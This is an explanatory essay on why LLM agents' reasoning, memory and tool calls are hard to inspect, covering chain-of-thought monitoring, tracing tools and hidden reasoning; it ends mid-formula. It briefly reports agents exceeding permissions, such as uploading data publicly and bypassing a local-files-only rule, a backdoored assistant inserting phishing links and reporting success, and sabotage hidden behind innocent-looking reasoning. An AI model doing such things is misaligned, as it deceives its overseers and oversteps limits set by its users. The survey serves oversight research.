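# Why the inner workings of LLM agents are hard to see: reasoning, memory and calls to outside services

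## How an LLM agent works, and how it differs from an ordinary program

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. Its developers train it by adjusting many billions of numbers, called weights, until its output is good, rather than writing the rules by which it chooses words. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action. Agents write and repair software, search for information, manage calendars and answer customers. Because agents alter files and records and sometimes spend money, the people who run them often need to know why an agent did what it did. Quite often they cannot tell, even when they can inspect the program.

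### The parts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming, divides an agent into a model and a harness.

The harness is the ordinary code around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs the actions specified in the model's output and stores the state of the work. The smallest harness in that study, Mini-SWE-agent, has only about 100 lines: a loop, a prompt template, a single tool that runs typed commands on the computer, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its published scores on a standard set of programming tasks fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger,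 although the developers measured their own systems, with different models and at different dates. The big products add permissions, recovery from failure, cost control and many more tools (Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43). The study covers roughly four million lines of code in total.

A tool is a function that the harness makes available to the model, such as one that looks up a reservation. The model can only request a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The harness or a provider's server then runs the tool.

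The context window is the text that a model can take in at one call, and it holds all the information the model has about the current task. The model's weights do not change between calls. Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, resends the entire conversation with every request. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces earlier parts with a shorter summary, which engineers call compaction. Whatever should outlast the session goes into a memory store, which consists of files or a database outside the model. The harness later copies text from this store back into the context. The agents that Pirch and colleagues examined keep their memory in several text files, with long-term lessons separate from the day's notes.

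Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe a general trend of developers moving work out of the model's weights and into persistent structures that people can inspect. For example, a customer's preference might become a line in a file. This makes an agent easier to understand, but the model still makes the choices.

### Rebooking a flight

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small artificial airline for testing agents. The airline has 300 flights between 20 American cities, 500 customers, 2,000 reservations, a policy in plain English, and thirteen tools that let an agent read or change the database. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the tools of a later version, including get_reservation_details, search_direct_flight and update_reservation_flights. The case below is invented, but it could run on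 a similar airline if the agent had a memory store.

Suppose a customer, Lena Ortiz, holds an economy ticket from Boston to Denver on Tuesday. She writes to the airline's agent that her meeting in Denver has moved to Thursday at three. She asks for a sensible flight that day and says any difference can be charged to the card on file. The agent's memory store still holds a note from a session with her in the spring: "Prefers not to fly before 9 a.m."

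The harness first assembles the input. It fetches the instructions that define the agent's job, the policy, the tool descriptions and the note, which it finds by searching the memory store. Then it adds Ortiz's message. In Codex, the input is a list in which every item has a role, and the roles rank in priority from system through developer and user down to assistant. Bolin points out that OpenAI's server turns this list into the final prompt, fixing the order of the opening items and supplying the system message itself, so whoever runs the harness does not compose quite everything the model receives. The text then becomes one sequence of tokens, which are integers that each stand for a short piece of text. The policy, the note and the request are all parts of this sequence.

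The model generates new tokens from this sequence one at a time, drawing each at random from the likely continuations. The first output contains some reasoning ("I need the reservation before I can look for alternatives") and a tool call, get_reservation_details, with Ortiz's reservation number as its argument. The harness parses the call, runs the function and appends the result to the list. Her ticket is ordinary economy, so the airline's ban on changes to the cheaper basic economy tickets doesn't apply. The harness sends the longer list back to the model, and the next output calls search_direct_flight for Thursday. The search finds two flights with free seats, one at 7:05 for the same fare and one at 10:40 for $85 more.

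The model's next output contains the reasoning "The 10:40 lands around 1 p.m., comfortably before the 3 p.m. meeting," and a call to update_reservation_flights with the number of the 10:40 flight. The harness executes the call, which changes the database and charges $85 to the card. In another output, the model calls a tool that saves notes, which adds the line "Prefers mid-morning flights, even at extra cost" to the memory store. The last output contains no tool call, only a message to Ortiz about her new flight, so the loop ends.

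Condensed from the pseudocode that Pirch and colleagues give for a whole agent, the harness's share of this is:

```
messages = [instructions, policy, tool_descriptions, note, request]
repeat:
    output = model(messages)
    add output to messages
    if output contains no tool call: stop
    result = run(tool call)
    add result to messages
```

Everything except the third line is ordinary code. Ortiz sees the final message and perhaps little else, because the airline's settings determine how much of the transcript she can see.

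The note would explain why she got the 10:40, but so would the word "sensible" in her request, a preference for mid-morning flights that the model picked up in training, or the order in which the search listed the two flights. The written reason doesn't help much, because the 7:05 would also have landed well before the meeting. An engineer at the airline can read all of this text and still not know which parts of it mattered.

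### The same task in ordinary code

A programmer could also write the rebooking by hand:

```
def rebook(reservation, day, profile):
    if reservation.cabin == "basic_economy":
        raise ChangeNotAllowed(reservation.id)
    flights = search_direct(reservation.origin, reservation.destination, day)
    flights = [f for f in flights if f.departs >= profile.earliest_departure]
    return min(flights, key=lambda f: f.price)
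```

With 9:00 in the profile as Ortiz's earliest departure, this function also returns the 10:40 flight, because the fifth line removes the 7:05 before the last line picks the cheapest flight left. An engineer can confirm this by setting the field to midnight and running the function again, which will then return the 7:05.

In an ordinary program, then, the engineer can point to the rule that produced a decision. An agent has rules too, but many of them are sentences rather than code. Yao and colleagues built some of their airline's restrictions into the tools, so that a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error no matter what the model wrote. Other restrictions exist only in the policy text. For example, the baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin, and the agent has to work out the number of paid bags and fill it in. Pirch and colleagues stress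 that instructions in an agent's text files guide the model without binding it, and that later text in the context can override them. The designer chooses how much to leave to such instructions. Barbaste and colleagues compared successive releases of the same harnesses a quarter apart and found that developers were moving behavioural policy out of the prompt and into configuration settings, which ordinary code reads.

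Programmers also rely on the stack trace, which lists the functions in progress when a program fails and the line from which each called the next. The harness produces a stack trace if the database drops its connection while the agent is rebooking, but not if the agent books the wrong flight, because the program hasn't crashed. An engineer who paused the program at that moment would find the same few functions in progress as for a correct booking: the loop, the tool runner and the update function. The handwritten version would not crash on a wrong booking either, but an engineer could use a debugger to stop at the fifth line and see the list of flights before and after that line runs.

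The two programs also store their state differently. The handwritten code keeps the earliest departure as a time of day in a named field and can reject any other kind of value. The agent keeps the sentence "Prefers not to fly before 9 a.m.", whose form doesn't show whether it is a firm requirement or a mild wish. Tool calls do have typed arguments, so a harness can check that a flight number is well formed, but the number of the 7:05 flight would also pass that check.

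Exact replay is harder still. The handwritten function returns the same flight every time if the database has not changed, but an agent samples its output and may return a different one. In the test airline, the database functions are deterministic and the customer (a second language model) gets the same brief on each trial, but both models sample their messages, which varies the conversation enough to change the outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. An agent that rebooks correctly in 8 of 10 trials has a pass^1 of 80 per cent and a pass^4 of 70/210, or one third. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, completed about 61 per cent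 of the same benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was roughly 25 per cent.

A saved transcript allows a weaker form of replay. An engineer can step through the recorded outputs and tool results in order, or feed them back through the harness to test it. This repeats the recorded steps without running the model again to generate them.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) defends computational reliabilism, a view that gives results more weight than reasons. On this view, a person can be justified in believing an algorithm's output because the algorithm is right most of the time and because signs of its reliability, such as tests and the competence of its makers, are available from outside. A high pass^k would be one such sign. The airline has good reason to want it before letting the agent serve customers, but it does little to help Ortiz with her $85. Good results also don't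 guarantee good conduct. The benchmark scores an agent mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one, and Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can reach the correct database while breaking the policy, for example by acting before the customer has confirmed.

The last item is versions. An ordinary program can come with a file that fixes the exact version of every library it uses, so that anyone can rebuild the same program later. The airline can do this for its harness, but other parts of the agent can still change. Codex has different instructions for different models, so changing the model also changes the prompt. Many harnesses find outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Bolin notes that MCP servers can change their list of tools mid-conversation. Updates can also arrive while an agent is working. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based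 Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team behind Claude Research, an Anthropic system in which one agent delegates searches to several others, had to run old and new versions side by side for this reason. The agent also edits its own memory. After the Thursday booking, the store contains a claim that Ortiz will pay extra for mid-morning flights, which she never said, so the system that handles her next request is somewhat different even if nobody at the airline has changed the code.

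Software that has been in use for years is seldom as tidy as the six-line function above, so the example makes conventional programs look easier to understand than they often are. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), describes climate models that have grown by accretion and are full of "kludges", local fixes that make the model work for no principled reason. She also describes two standard cosmology programs, CLASS and CAMB, that implement the same function. When scientists on the Dark Energy Survey compared the two programs' results, they found coding errors that the field had not known about. These are all ordinary programs with expert users, and a real airline's reservation system may well be closer to them than to the six-line example.

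Conversely, the bugs in most of an agent's code have ordinary causes. Bolin reports that early support for MCP tools in Codex failed to list the tools in a consistent order, so the provider could not reuse computation from earlier requests. Engineers can find that sort of bug by reading the code. But they could read the whole harness and still not know whether the inconsistent order ever changed which tool the model picked.

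### Three kinds of transparency

*AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed papers from January 2022 to April 2024 and identified four gaps in knowledge about protecting agents: unpredictable users, varied environments, untrusted outside parties and "complexity in internal executions". An agent repeatedly reformats prompts, plans and uses tools, and many of its intermediate states are implicit, so security problems can go unnoticed for too long. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an email assistant with a hidden backdoor to write to a friend. The assistant adds a phishing link to the message and then reports the task as finished.

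The word "implicit" covers two rather different conditions here. The phishing link had to pass through the harness on its way out, so a log of tool calls would have contained it. Whatever in the model produced the link did not pass through any point where such a log would have recorded it. Creel's three kinds of transparency help separate these conditions, although she was writing about scientific computing, before LLM agents existed in their present form. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a system follows, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. She argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

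The handwritten function's algorithm is easy to state: it picks the cheapest direct flight after the customer's earliest hour. The agent uses several algorithms, including the loop, which anyone can know. Creel notes that a machine-learning system has at least two more, the procedure that guides its training and the procedure that it learns. Engineers understand the training procedure, but nobody can write down the learned procedure, which chose the 10:40, as a rule about flights.

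Anyone with the source code and enough patience can examine the structure of the harness. The model is different. Creel observes that, given the weights and the input, one could trace the response of every artificial neuron through the layers of a network, at least a small one, and in that sense know how code realises the algorithm. The trace would still leave unclear why the network gave its answer and how much each neuron contributed. An engineer could check every multiplication behind the choice of flight without learning anything more about the note.

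An agent does comparatively well on run transparency because so much of what passes between its parts is text. If the airline kept everything, an engineer can read the exact messages the harness sent, including the note, and every call and result that followed. The engineer can then find faults that no study of the code would reveal. Creel's example is software that uses records of past arrests to predict whether defendants will reoffend. If the police arrest some groups more readily than others, the bias is in the data, and neither the algorithm nor the code will reveal it. Ortiz's note could go wrong in the same way. Perhaps she wanted a late flight in the spring because of a single early appointment, and the agent recorded it as a standing preference. In that case, the harness worked and the model made reasonable use of what it received, but one line of a text file was wrong.

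All of this depends on someone having kept records. Users of Claude Research complained that it missed easy-to-find information. According to Ge and colleagues, the team could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools until it added tracing to the live system. One developer in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of people who build multi-agent systems, says developers usually start thinking about transparency after something has gone wrong. Even a careful operator sees less than Creel's definition requires. An airline that rents its model over the internet cannot see the hardware. In Codex, the model's reasoning comes back as a readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt but the user's harness cannot.

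How much this matters depends on what someone wants to know. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), which takes up Creel's scheme, separates questions that the structure of a process can settle from questions that need the record of a particular run. On the test airline, the structure is enough to establish that the agent could not have charged a card that is not in Ortiz's profile, because the tool checks for that. Establishing whether the input contained the note when the model chose the flight requires the record, which is enough to settle the question. Ortiz's own question, why she paid $85 more, is harder. An engineer can tell her what the model received and what it wrote, but can only guess at what led from one to the other.

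## Four views of what makes agents hard to understand

People who work on agents give different reasons why the airline's engineer can only guess what led to Ortiz's extra $85. Some think that agents are about as readable as complicated software gets, and that the engineer should begin with what the model wrote. Others blame a lack of instruments and would record the agent from outside, where it connects to the network and the operating system. Many interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, think that even a complete record of the text wouldn't explain the choice, because the text doesn't contain the computation that produced it. Several writers on governance and billing point out that much of the missing record exists on machines that belong to somebody else. These are the readability, instruments, computation and disclosure views, respectively.

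### Agents are unusually readable

The instructions, the memory, the tool calls and a good deal of the reasoning in the rebooking were text that anyone could read. A human travel agent would have left only a booking and perhaps an email. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) says that developers can design agents to record their own activities in detail, which arguably makes their actions more legible than those of human agents, though it still considers today's agents black boxes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes reasoning in words as "pre-interpreted", because it is already in sentences and nobody has to decode it from numbers. This helps only if the system uses those sentences to reach its answer, rather than writing them on request after reaching it some other way.

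*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that current models do use their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer or act. The researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, want automated monitors to read this reasoning and flag signs that an agent intends to misbehave.

Their main argument is about working memory. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what the layers below it have computed for this token and earlier ones, but a result from the top of the stack can only get back to the bottom if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. So a model with 100 layers can take roughly 100 steps, each depending on the last, before it has to write something. By writing fifty tokens, it can chain together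 about fifty times as many. Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,738 by 9,216, and a transformer similarly needs to write down any long piece of reasoning.

Even when a model reasons in text, people may not be able to understand it, because the model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learned from human writing to use language much as humans do. On hard enough tasks, they argue, the model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can read it. They call this combination the "externalized reasoning property".

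For this to make agents safer, they must also assume that the most serious misbehaviour takes planning. An agent that wanted to sabotage a project, or to copy itself to another computer unnoticed, would have to think it through and write some of it down. They consider this likely for many of the worst risks but leave the question open. They also admit that the written reasoning might look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network. The argument is of little use to Ortiz, because choosing between two flights is probably easy enough for a model to do without writing anything. For easy tasks, Korbak and colleagues rely on the weaker point that models often think out loud even when they don't need to.

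They also have a reason to expect the reasoning to be somewhat candid. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. Answers must look helpful and harmless to be rewarded, while the reasoning only has to help produce the answer. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training would discourage in an answer, such as an intention to cheat.

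All of this depends on how developers build models now, so the paper's subtitle calls the opportunity "fragile". With much more reinforcement learning, the reasoning might drift away from readable English. Developers who reward short or inoffensive reasoning may get text that reflects the real process less accurately. Even rewarding only the answers can have some of this effect, because the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning. New architectures might also let a model reason at length in internal numbers, so that it no longer needs to write. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how well a monitor can read their models and to weigh the result when they decide what to train and release. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (roughly, whether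 all of it is there). Laboratories already rely on such monitoring to some extent. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists it as one layer of the company's safety work, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review.

### The instruments are missing

Engineers who operate software are used to seeing what their systems do. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) contrasts agents with ordinary computers, on which engineers can audit every system call, meaning every request by a program to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. For large online services, engineers also have dashboards that count a service as healthy when it returns the standard code for success, but an agent that books the wrong flight returns that code too.

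AgentOps, the practice of operating agents in live use, is an attempt to build the equivalent instruments. Dong, Lu and Zhu (2024) argue for it in *AgentOps* on safety grounds, because agents act on their own and don't behave the same way every time.

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) find that each kind of existing tool shows only part of what an agent does. Tools built into the agent's own software record prompts and tool calls, but they can't follow what happens once the agent runs a typed command that starts other programs. Tools in the operating system record every file and connection, but not what they are for, so an agent writing a script to analyse data looks the same as a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. Zheng and colleagues call the distance between the two records the "semantic gap" and propose to close it with boundary tracing, which captures an agent's traffic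 with the model and its effects on the computer from outside the agent's software, then matches them up. They argue that agent software changes all the time, but an agent can only affect the world through the operating system or the network, and those interfaces change slowly.

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, add that an agent's own log is good evidence only if the agent is cooperative, because it holds only what the agent reports. Suppose an agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private login keys and uploads them to a stranger's server. The agent's log would show only the command that started the script. A recorder in the operating system would list the key files and the server's address, whether the agent acted deliberately or a hidden instruction steered it. Bühler and colleagues call such evidence "complete" at the operating-system boundary.

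They also mention two cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, an agent that already had the right data on its own machine uploaded it to a public website without permission, just to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the other, several agents building a spreadsheet together had been told to use only local files. A fault kept them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing service. In either case, someone who checked only the finished work could easily have found nothing wrong with it.

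Some claims for tracing go much further. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a platform for overseeing AI systems, presents tracing as a way to turn their opaque workings into cryptographically protected records that give "immutable ground truth". Such protection can show that nobody altered an entry after the software wrote it, but not that the entries include whatever caused the agent to act.

The engineers find many faults with one another's tools, and mostly treat them as reasons to build better ones. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, object that Zheng and colleagues' tool loses actions that an agent schedules for hours later. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that tracing the two ends of a tool call separately doesn't show the whole call. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that current logs capture local actions well but aren't enough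 to reconstruct how authority passed from a person to an agent and on to other agents. *Towards an Agent Operating System* raises the question of what to record. A single model call is too small a unit, a complete run takes a lot of storage, and a stale memory that the agent picks up at step 3 may not cause a failure until step 18.

### The text leaves out the computation

Even with every available instrument, the airline would have a record of the text but would not know whether the note about early flights had affected what the agent did.

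Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about written reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They define an explanation as an account of why and how a model produced an output. They call it faithful if it correctly describes the important causes and their relations, though it may simplify, as any useful explanation does. They set out four criteria, which are easy to apply to the sentence the model wrote for Ortiz, "The 10:40 lands around 1 p.m., comfortably before the 3 p.m. meeting."

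The sentence should be causally relevant, so replacing it with its opposite should change the choice. The choice should also depend on the stated reasoning, so that the sentence doesn't merely justify a choice already made on other grounds. The account should be complete, mentioning every critical factor, including the note if it was one. Lastly, the reasoning should be sound, which the model's sentence isn't, since it fits the 7:05 equally well. Barez and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about soundness. They list it among the jointly necessary properties but also say it isn't strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately.

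They doubt that current models can meet such a standard reliably, because a transformer computes many things at once while a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may write out a division step by step. At the same time, different components may be recalling the answer, recognising 24 from the eight times table and working out the quotient, and the written steps can describe at most one of these routes.

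One route can also produce the same answer when another is removed. Suppose the note and the word "sensible" in Ortiz's message would each have been enough to lead the model to the 10:40. An engineer who deletes the note and reruns the model may then get the same flight and wrongly conclude that the note played no part. Barez and colleagues concede that the evidence for this picture comes mostly from smaller models, but they expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones because the basic architecture is the same.

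One objection is that people rationalise too, and we still deal with travel agents whose stated reasons might not be the real ones. Barez and colleagues answer that in serious matters people's accounts can be checked against documents and other evidence, whereas many users of written reasoning don't check it against anything. Training can also push a model, deliberately or not, to keep its aims out of the text, which is not how people normally learn to reason. And inspecting a network doesn't raise the ethical problem that inspecting a person's brain at will would.

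To find out how often research relies on unchecked reasoning, they collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought, and had GPT-4o classify them. In 217 of these papers, including 14 of the 35 medical ones, the method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this doubt further. Training rewarded the model for its answers, so the accompanying text counts as a report only because readers treat it as one. The same applies to the output of a newer kind of interpretability tool, which describes a network's internal state in words and is scored on how well another model can rebuild that state from the words. A high score doesn't make the words an explanation, so someone convinced that the answer lies inside the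 network shouldn't automatically trust a tool that claims to translate its internal state.

Korbak and colleagues start from much the same fact, that nobody grades the reasoning during training. They think the reasoning might be candid because the model gains nothing by making it look good. The opposing view is that, without grading, nothing ties the reasoning to the truth. Both can be right, because reasoning can be more candid than text written to make a good impression and still not accurately explain why the model acted as it did.

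*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a gap in the text isn't necessarily a fault, because an explanation in ordinary language is compressed and can't be expected to mention every influence. A chain of thought that leaves out a hint in the question may be incomplete without being false. Barez and colleagues already allow for compression, so the remaining disagreement is about which omissions are serious. If the note made the difference in choosing the 10:40, leaving it out seems serious to me only in the sense that Ortiz would care about. It might matter less for predicting the next booking.

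### The records are in other hands

An engineer at the airline can only study what the airline has. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls for visibility, meaning information about "where, why, how, and by whom" agents are used. A footnote distinguishes this from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output, so the paper doesn't try to determine what the note did. Chan and colleagues are concerned with accountability. When people delegate work to other people, institutions provide ways to check on them. Employers review performance, shareholders receive audits, and citizens can request government records. An agent can take many consequential actions before anyone notices, and testers can't foresee every tool that a customer will connect to it, so Chan and colleagues conclude that somebody needs information about agents in actual use.

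Different parties hold different parts of the information. The company that runs an agent can normally see all its inputs and outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only the requests to that tool. Some harms show up only when someone combines these parts. For example, a single agent raising a price may be harmless, but a group of agents raising prices in step may be colluding. Chan and colleagues therefore assess identifiers for agents, live monitoring and activity logs as ways to make more of this information available.

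Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, treat hidden work as a billing problem. Customers pay for reasoning and agent-to-agent calls they can't see, so they can't check that the provider did the work or used the model it charged for. The researchers want audits that protect the provider's secrets. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that typically withhold text from reasoning or tool use and still charge for it.

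Sun and colleagues list three reasons for providers to hide a model's internals. Raw reasoning is long, messy and sometimes wrong, so it could overwhelm users. It could also help rivals copy a system or attackers break its safeguards, and hiding the internals lets developers change them without disturbing customers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, cites user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as reasons for hiding it. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Simon Willison says he is "not at all happy" with the decision and takes "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI doesn't want other companies to train on its model's reasoning.

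The complaint about messiness is the weakest of these. The developer Armin Ronacher agrees that long and confusing reasoning should probably be kept separate from what users normally see, but a provider could do that and still supply the reasoning on request. Concerns about secrecy and security are harder to dismiss, because anyone who can read the reasoning can also copy it.

Protecting privacy can also make agents harder to understand. Chan and colleagues observe that if agents do more on people's behalf, a log of what an agent did is close to a log of what the person did, which governments or companies could abuse. Some providers promise business customers that they will keep no logs at all, so there is no record to disclose.

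### Holding several views at once

Few people hold only one of these views. Yoshua Bengio, for example, co-wrote both *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The two papers are compatible because a monitor needs only some sign of trouble in the written reasoning, whereas an explanation has to include the causes that mattered. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge in the first paper that written reasoning is incomplete, and Barez and colleagues recommend in the second that developers keep using it for monitoring.

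Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, combine the instruments and disclosure views. In their example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients, logging every model call and reasoning step would cost too much, and even if the bank paid, the data would be spread across companies that don't share it. Bühler and colleagues likewise point out that when reasoning is encrypted, the customer's log shows an agent's actions but not its reasoning. To the objection that people should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them, Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions matter but work only against failures that someone predicted.

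The readability and disclosure views are harder to reconcile. If the reasoning is so informative, there is a case for showing it to the people it affects. OpenAI argues that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts unaltered, so the company can't train those thoughts to follow its policies, and it doesn't want customers to see thoughts that it hasn't trained in this way. A company could publish the reasoning and still leave it untrained, but Korbak and colleagues worry that once embarrassing reasoning became public, the company would be under pressure to train it to look safe, and the reasoning would lose its value for monitoring. They make no recommendation either way.

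### The questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could settle, at least in part:

- Does a model's written reasoning contain what decided its action? Korbak and colleagues expect it to contain a useful part on hard tasks, while Barez and colleagues want a causal test before anyone relies on it as an explanation.
- How much can a model work out without writing anything down, and is that amount growing? The readability view depends heavily on the answer.
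- If a sentence was in the context window, or came from a memory store, did it affect the action? The computation view implies that reading a log can't settle this.
- Does a recording made where the agent meets the computer and the network include the events that matter, even if they happen days later or on another company's machines?
- Would wider access to providers' records help outsiders explain failures, and would it spoil the reasoning as a source of evidence?
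- How good does an explanation have to be? Stopping a suspicious payment takes less than telling Ortiz why she paid $85 more, and deciding who should refund her may take something else again.

The last question is partly about purposes, and no experiment will answer it. On the others, each view takes a risk.

Korbak and colleagues claim only that hard tasks force models to reason visibly, so a model's failure to mention a hint in a multiple-choice question is weak evidence against the readability view. Much stronger evidence would be a model that carried out long and difficult sabotage while its reasoning stayed innocent or unreadable. Evidence that monitors couldn't follow the reasoning would also count against the view. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a result of this kind, in which monitors with access to the correct answer relied heavily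 on comparing conclusions.

The obvious way to test the instruments view is to give engineers complete recordings of failed runs and measure how often they find the cause and agree on it. If they usually couldn't, or if harmful and harmless runs left the same traces, better recording would not solve the problem. A high success rate would be evidence against the view that a full record is of little use without a look inside the network.

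The computation view would also be weaker if explanations based on text alone predicted an agent's behavior in changed circumstances as well as explanations based on the network's internals. Evidence from experiments that change the input and rerun the agent is less clear-cut. If removing Ortiz's note reliably changed the flight, the engineer would learn that the note mattered without examining the model's internals. That would weaken the case for interpretability tools, but the original record could still be called insufficient, since the engineer had to go beyond it.

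The disclosure view can be tested inside the laboratories, which run their own agents on their own models, so little is hidden from them. If their engineers, with the raw reasoning and all the server logs, explained failures no better than customers do, secrecy could hardly be the main problem. In June 2026, Google published a plan for monitoring its internal agents. Srikumar and Nguyen quote the company as expecting "increasingly costly measures" to contain and oversee them. Full access therefore doesn't prevent oversight from becoming costly, but the remark doesn't show how often Google's engineers can work out why an agent did what it did.

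## Whether written reasoning shows what decided an action

Korbak and colleagues argue that hard tasks force a transformer to reason in text, which serves as its working memory. But if the model can do a lot of computation between one token and the next, an agent could choose a complicated action without writing down any of the reasoning behind it.

### How much a model can do before it writes

Counting layers gives only a rough answer, because each layer contains many operations and engineers don't always agree on what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation in a model that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. In an ordinary LLM, people can read the tokens but not what happens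 between them, so the measure covers the computation that produces a single token.

To count the steps, they treat the network as a circuit of very simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that don't depend on one another can run at the same time and together count as one step. The depth of a circuit is the number of steps on its longest path, and the depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function f:

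```
Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f
               of the max over paths P in C of length(P)
```

Only circuits of a reasonable size qualify (formally, polynomial in the number of the network's weights). Without this limit, any network would look shallow, because a huge table could list the answer to every possible input.

The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four artificial neurons each, and one output. A hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. The neurons in the first hidden layer have only one input, so they have nothing to add.

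```
first hidden layer     multiply 1            ReLU 1      2
second hidden layer    multiply 1    add 2   ReLU 1      4
output                 multiply 1    add 2               3
total                                                    9
```

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors at Google DeepMind did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published. The smallest, with a billion weights, has a depth of at most 4,490, and the largest, with 27 billion, at most 11,662. These are upper bounds because nobody can search every possible circuit for a shallower one. The formula for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context, so doubling the context adds only 20 steps. Each step is about as small as a single addition, and summing a thousand numbers takes ten steps, so eleven thousand steps is less thinking than it may sound.

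Some other designs would allow much longer chains of hidden operations. In continuous latent reasoning, a model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. If people can't read those states, the hidden chain grows in proportion to the number of steps. A model as deep as the largest Gemma that took 1,000 such steps could run a hidden chain of more than 11 million operations. A memory store that held internal numbers, which the model could read, process further and write back, would remove the limit on the chain's length. A store of ordinary text, like the airline's, doesn't make the hidden chain longer.

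The measure depends on a judgement about what people can read, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this has no clean definition. A token counts as readable whether or not its sentence is true. Depth also limits only how much a model could compute without writing anything down. Researchers have to run experiments to learn whether the reasoning a model writes reflects what decided its action.

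### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's written reasoning shows what decided its answer, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint such as "I think the answer is A". If the hint makes the model switch to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always the first option. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons. Those models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two models from early 2025 that developers had trained to reason at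 length. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25 per cent of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about 39 per cent.

Because models sample their answers, a single switch could be chance, so newer experiments compare rates. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a score that Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Suppose the airline reran Ortiz's booking many times, and the agent chose the 10:40 in 80 per cent of runs with the note about early flights and in 60 per cent without it. Then the note must have made a difference in at least a quarter of the runs that had the note and ended with the 10:40:

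```
R     = (rate with cue - rate without cue) / rate with cue
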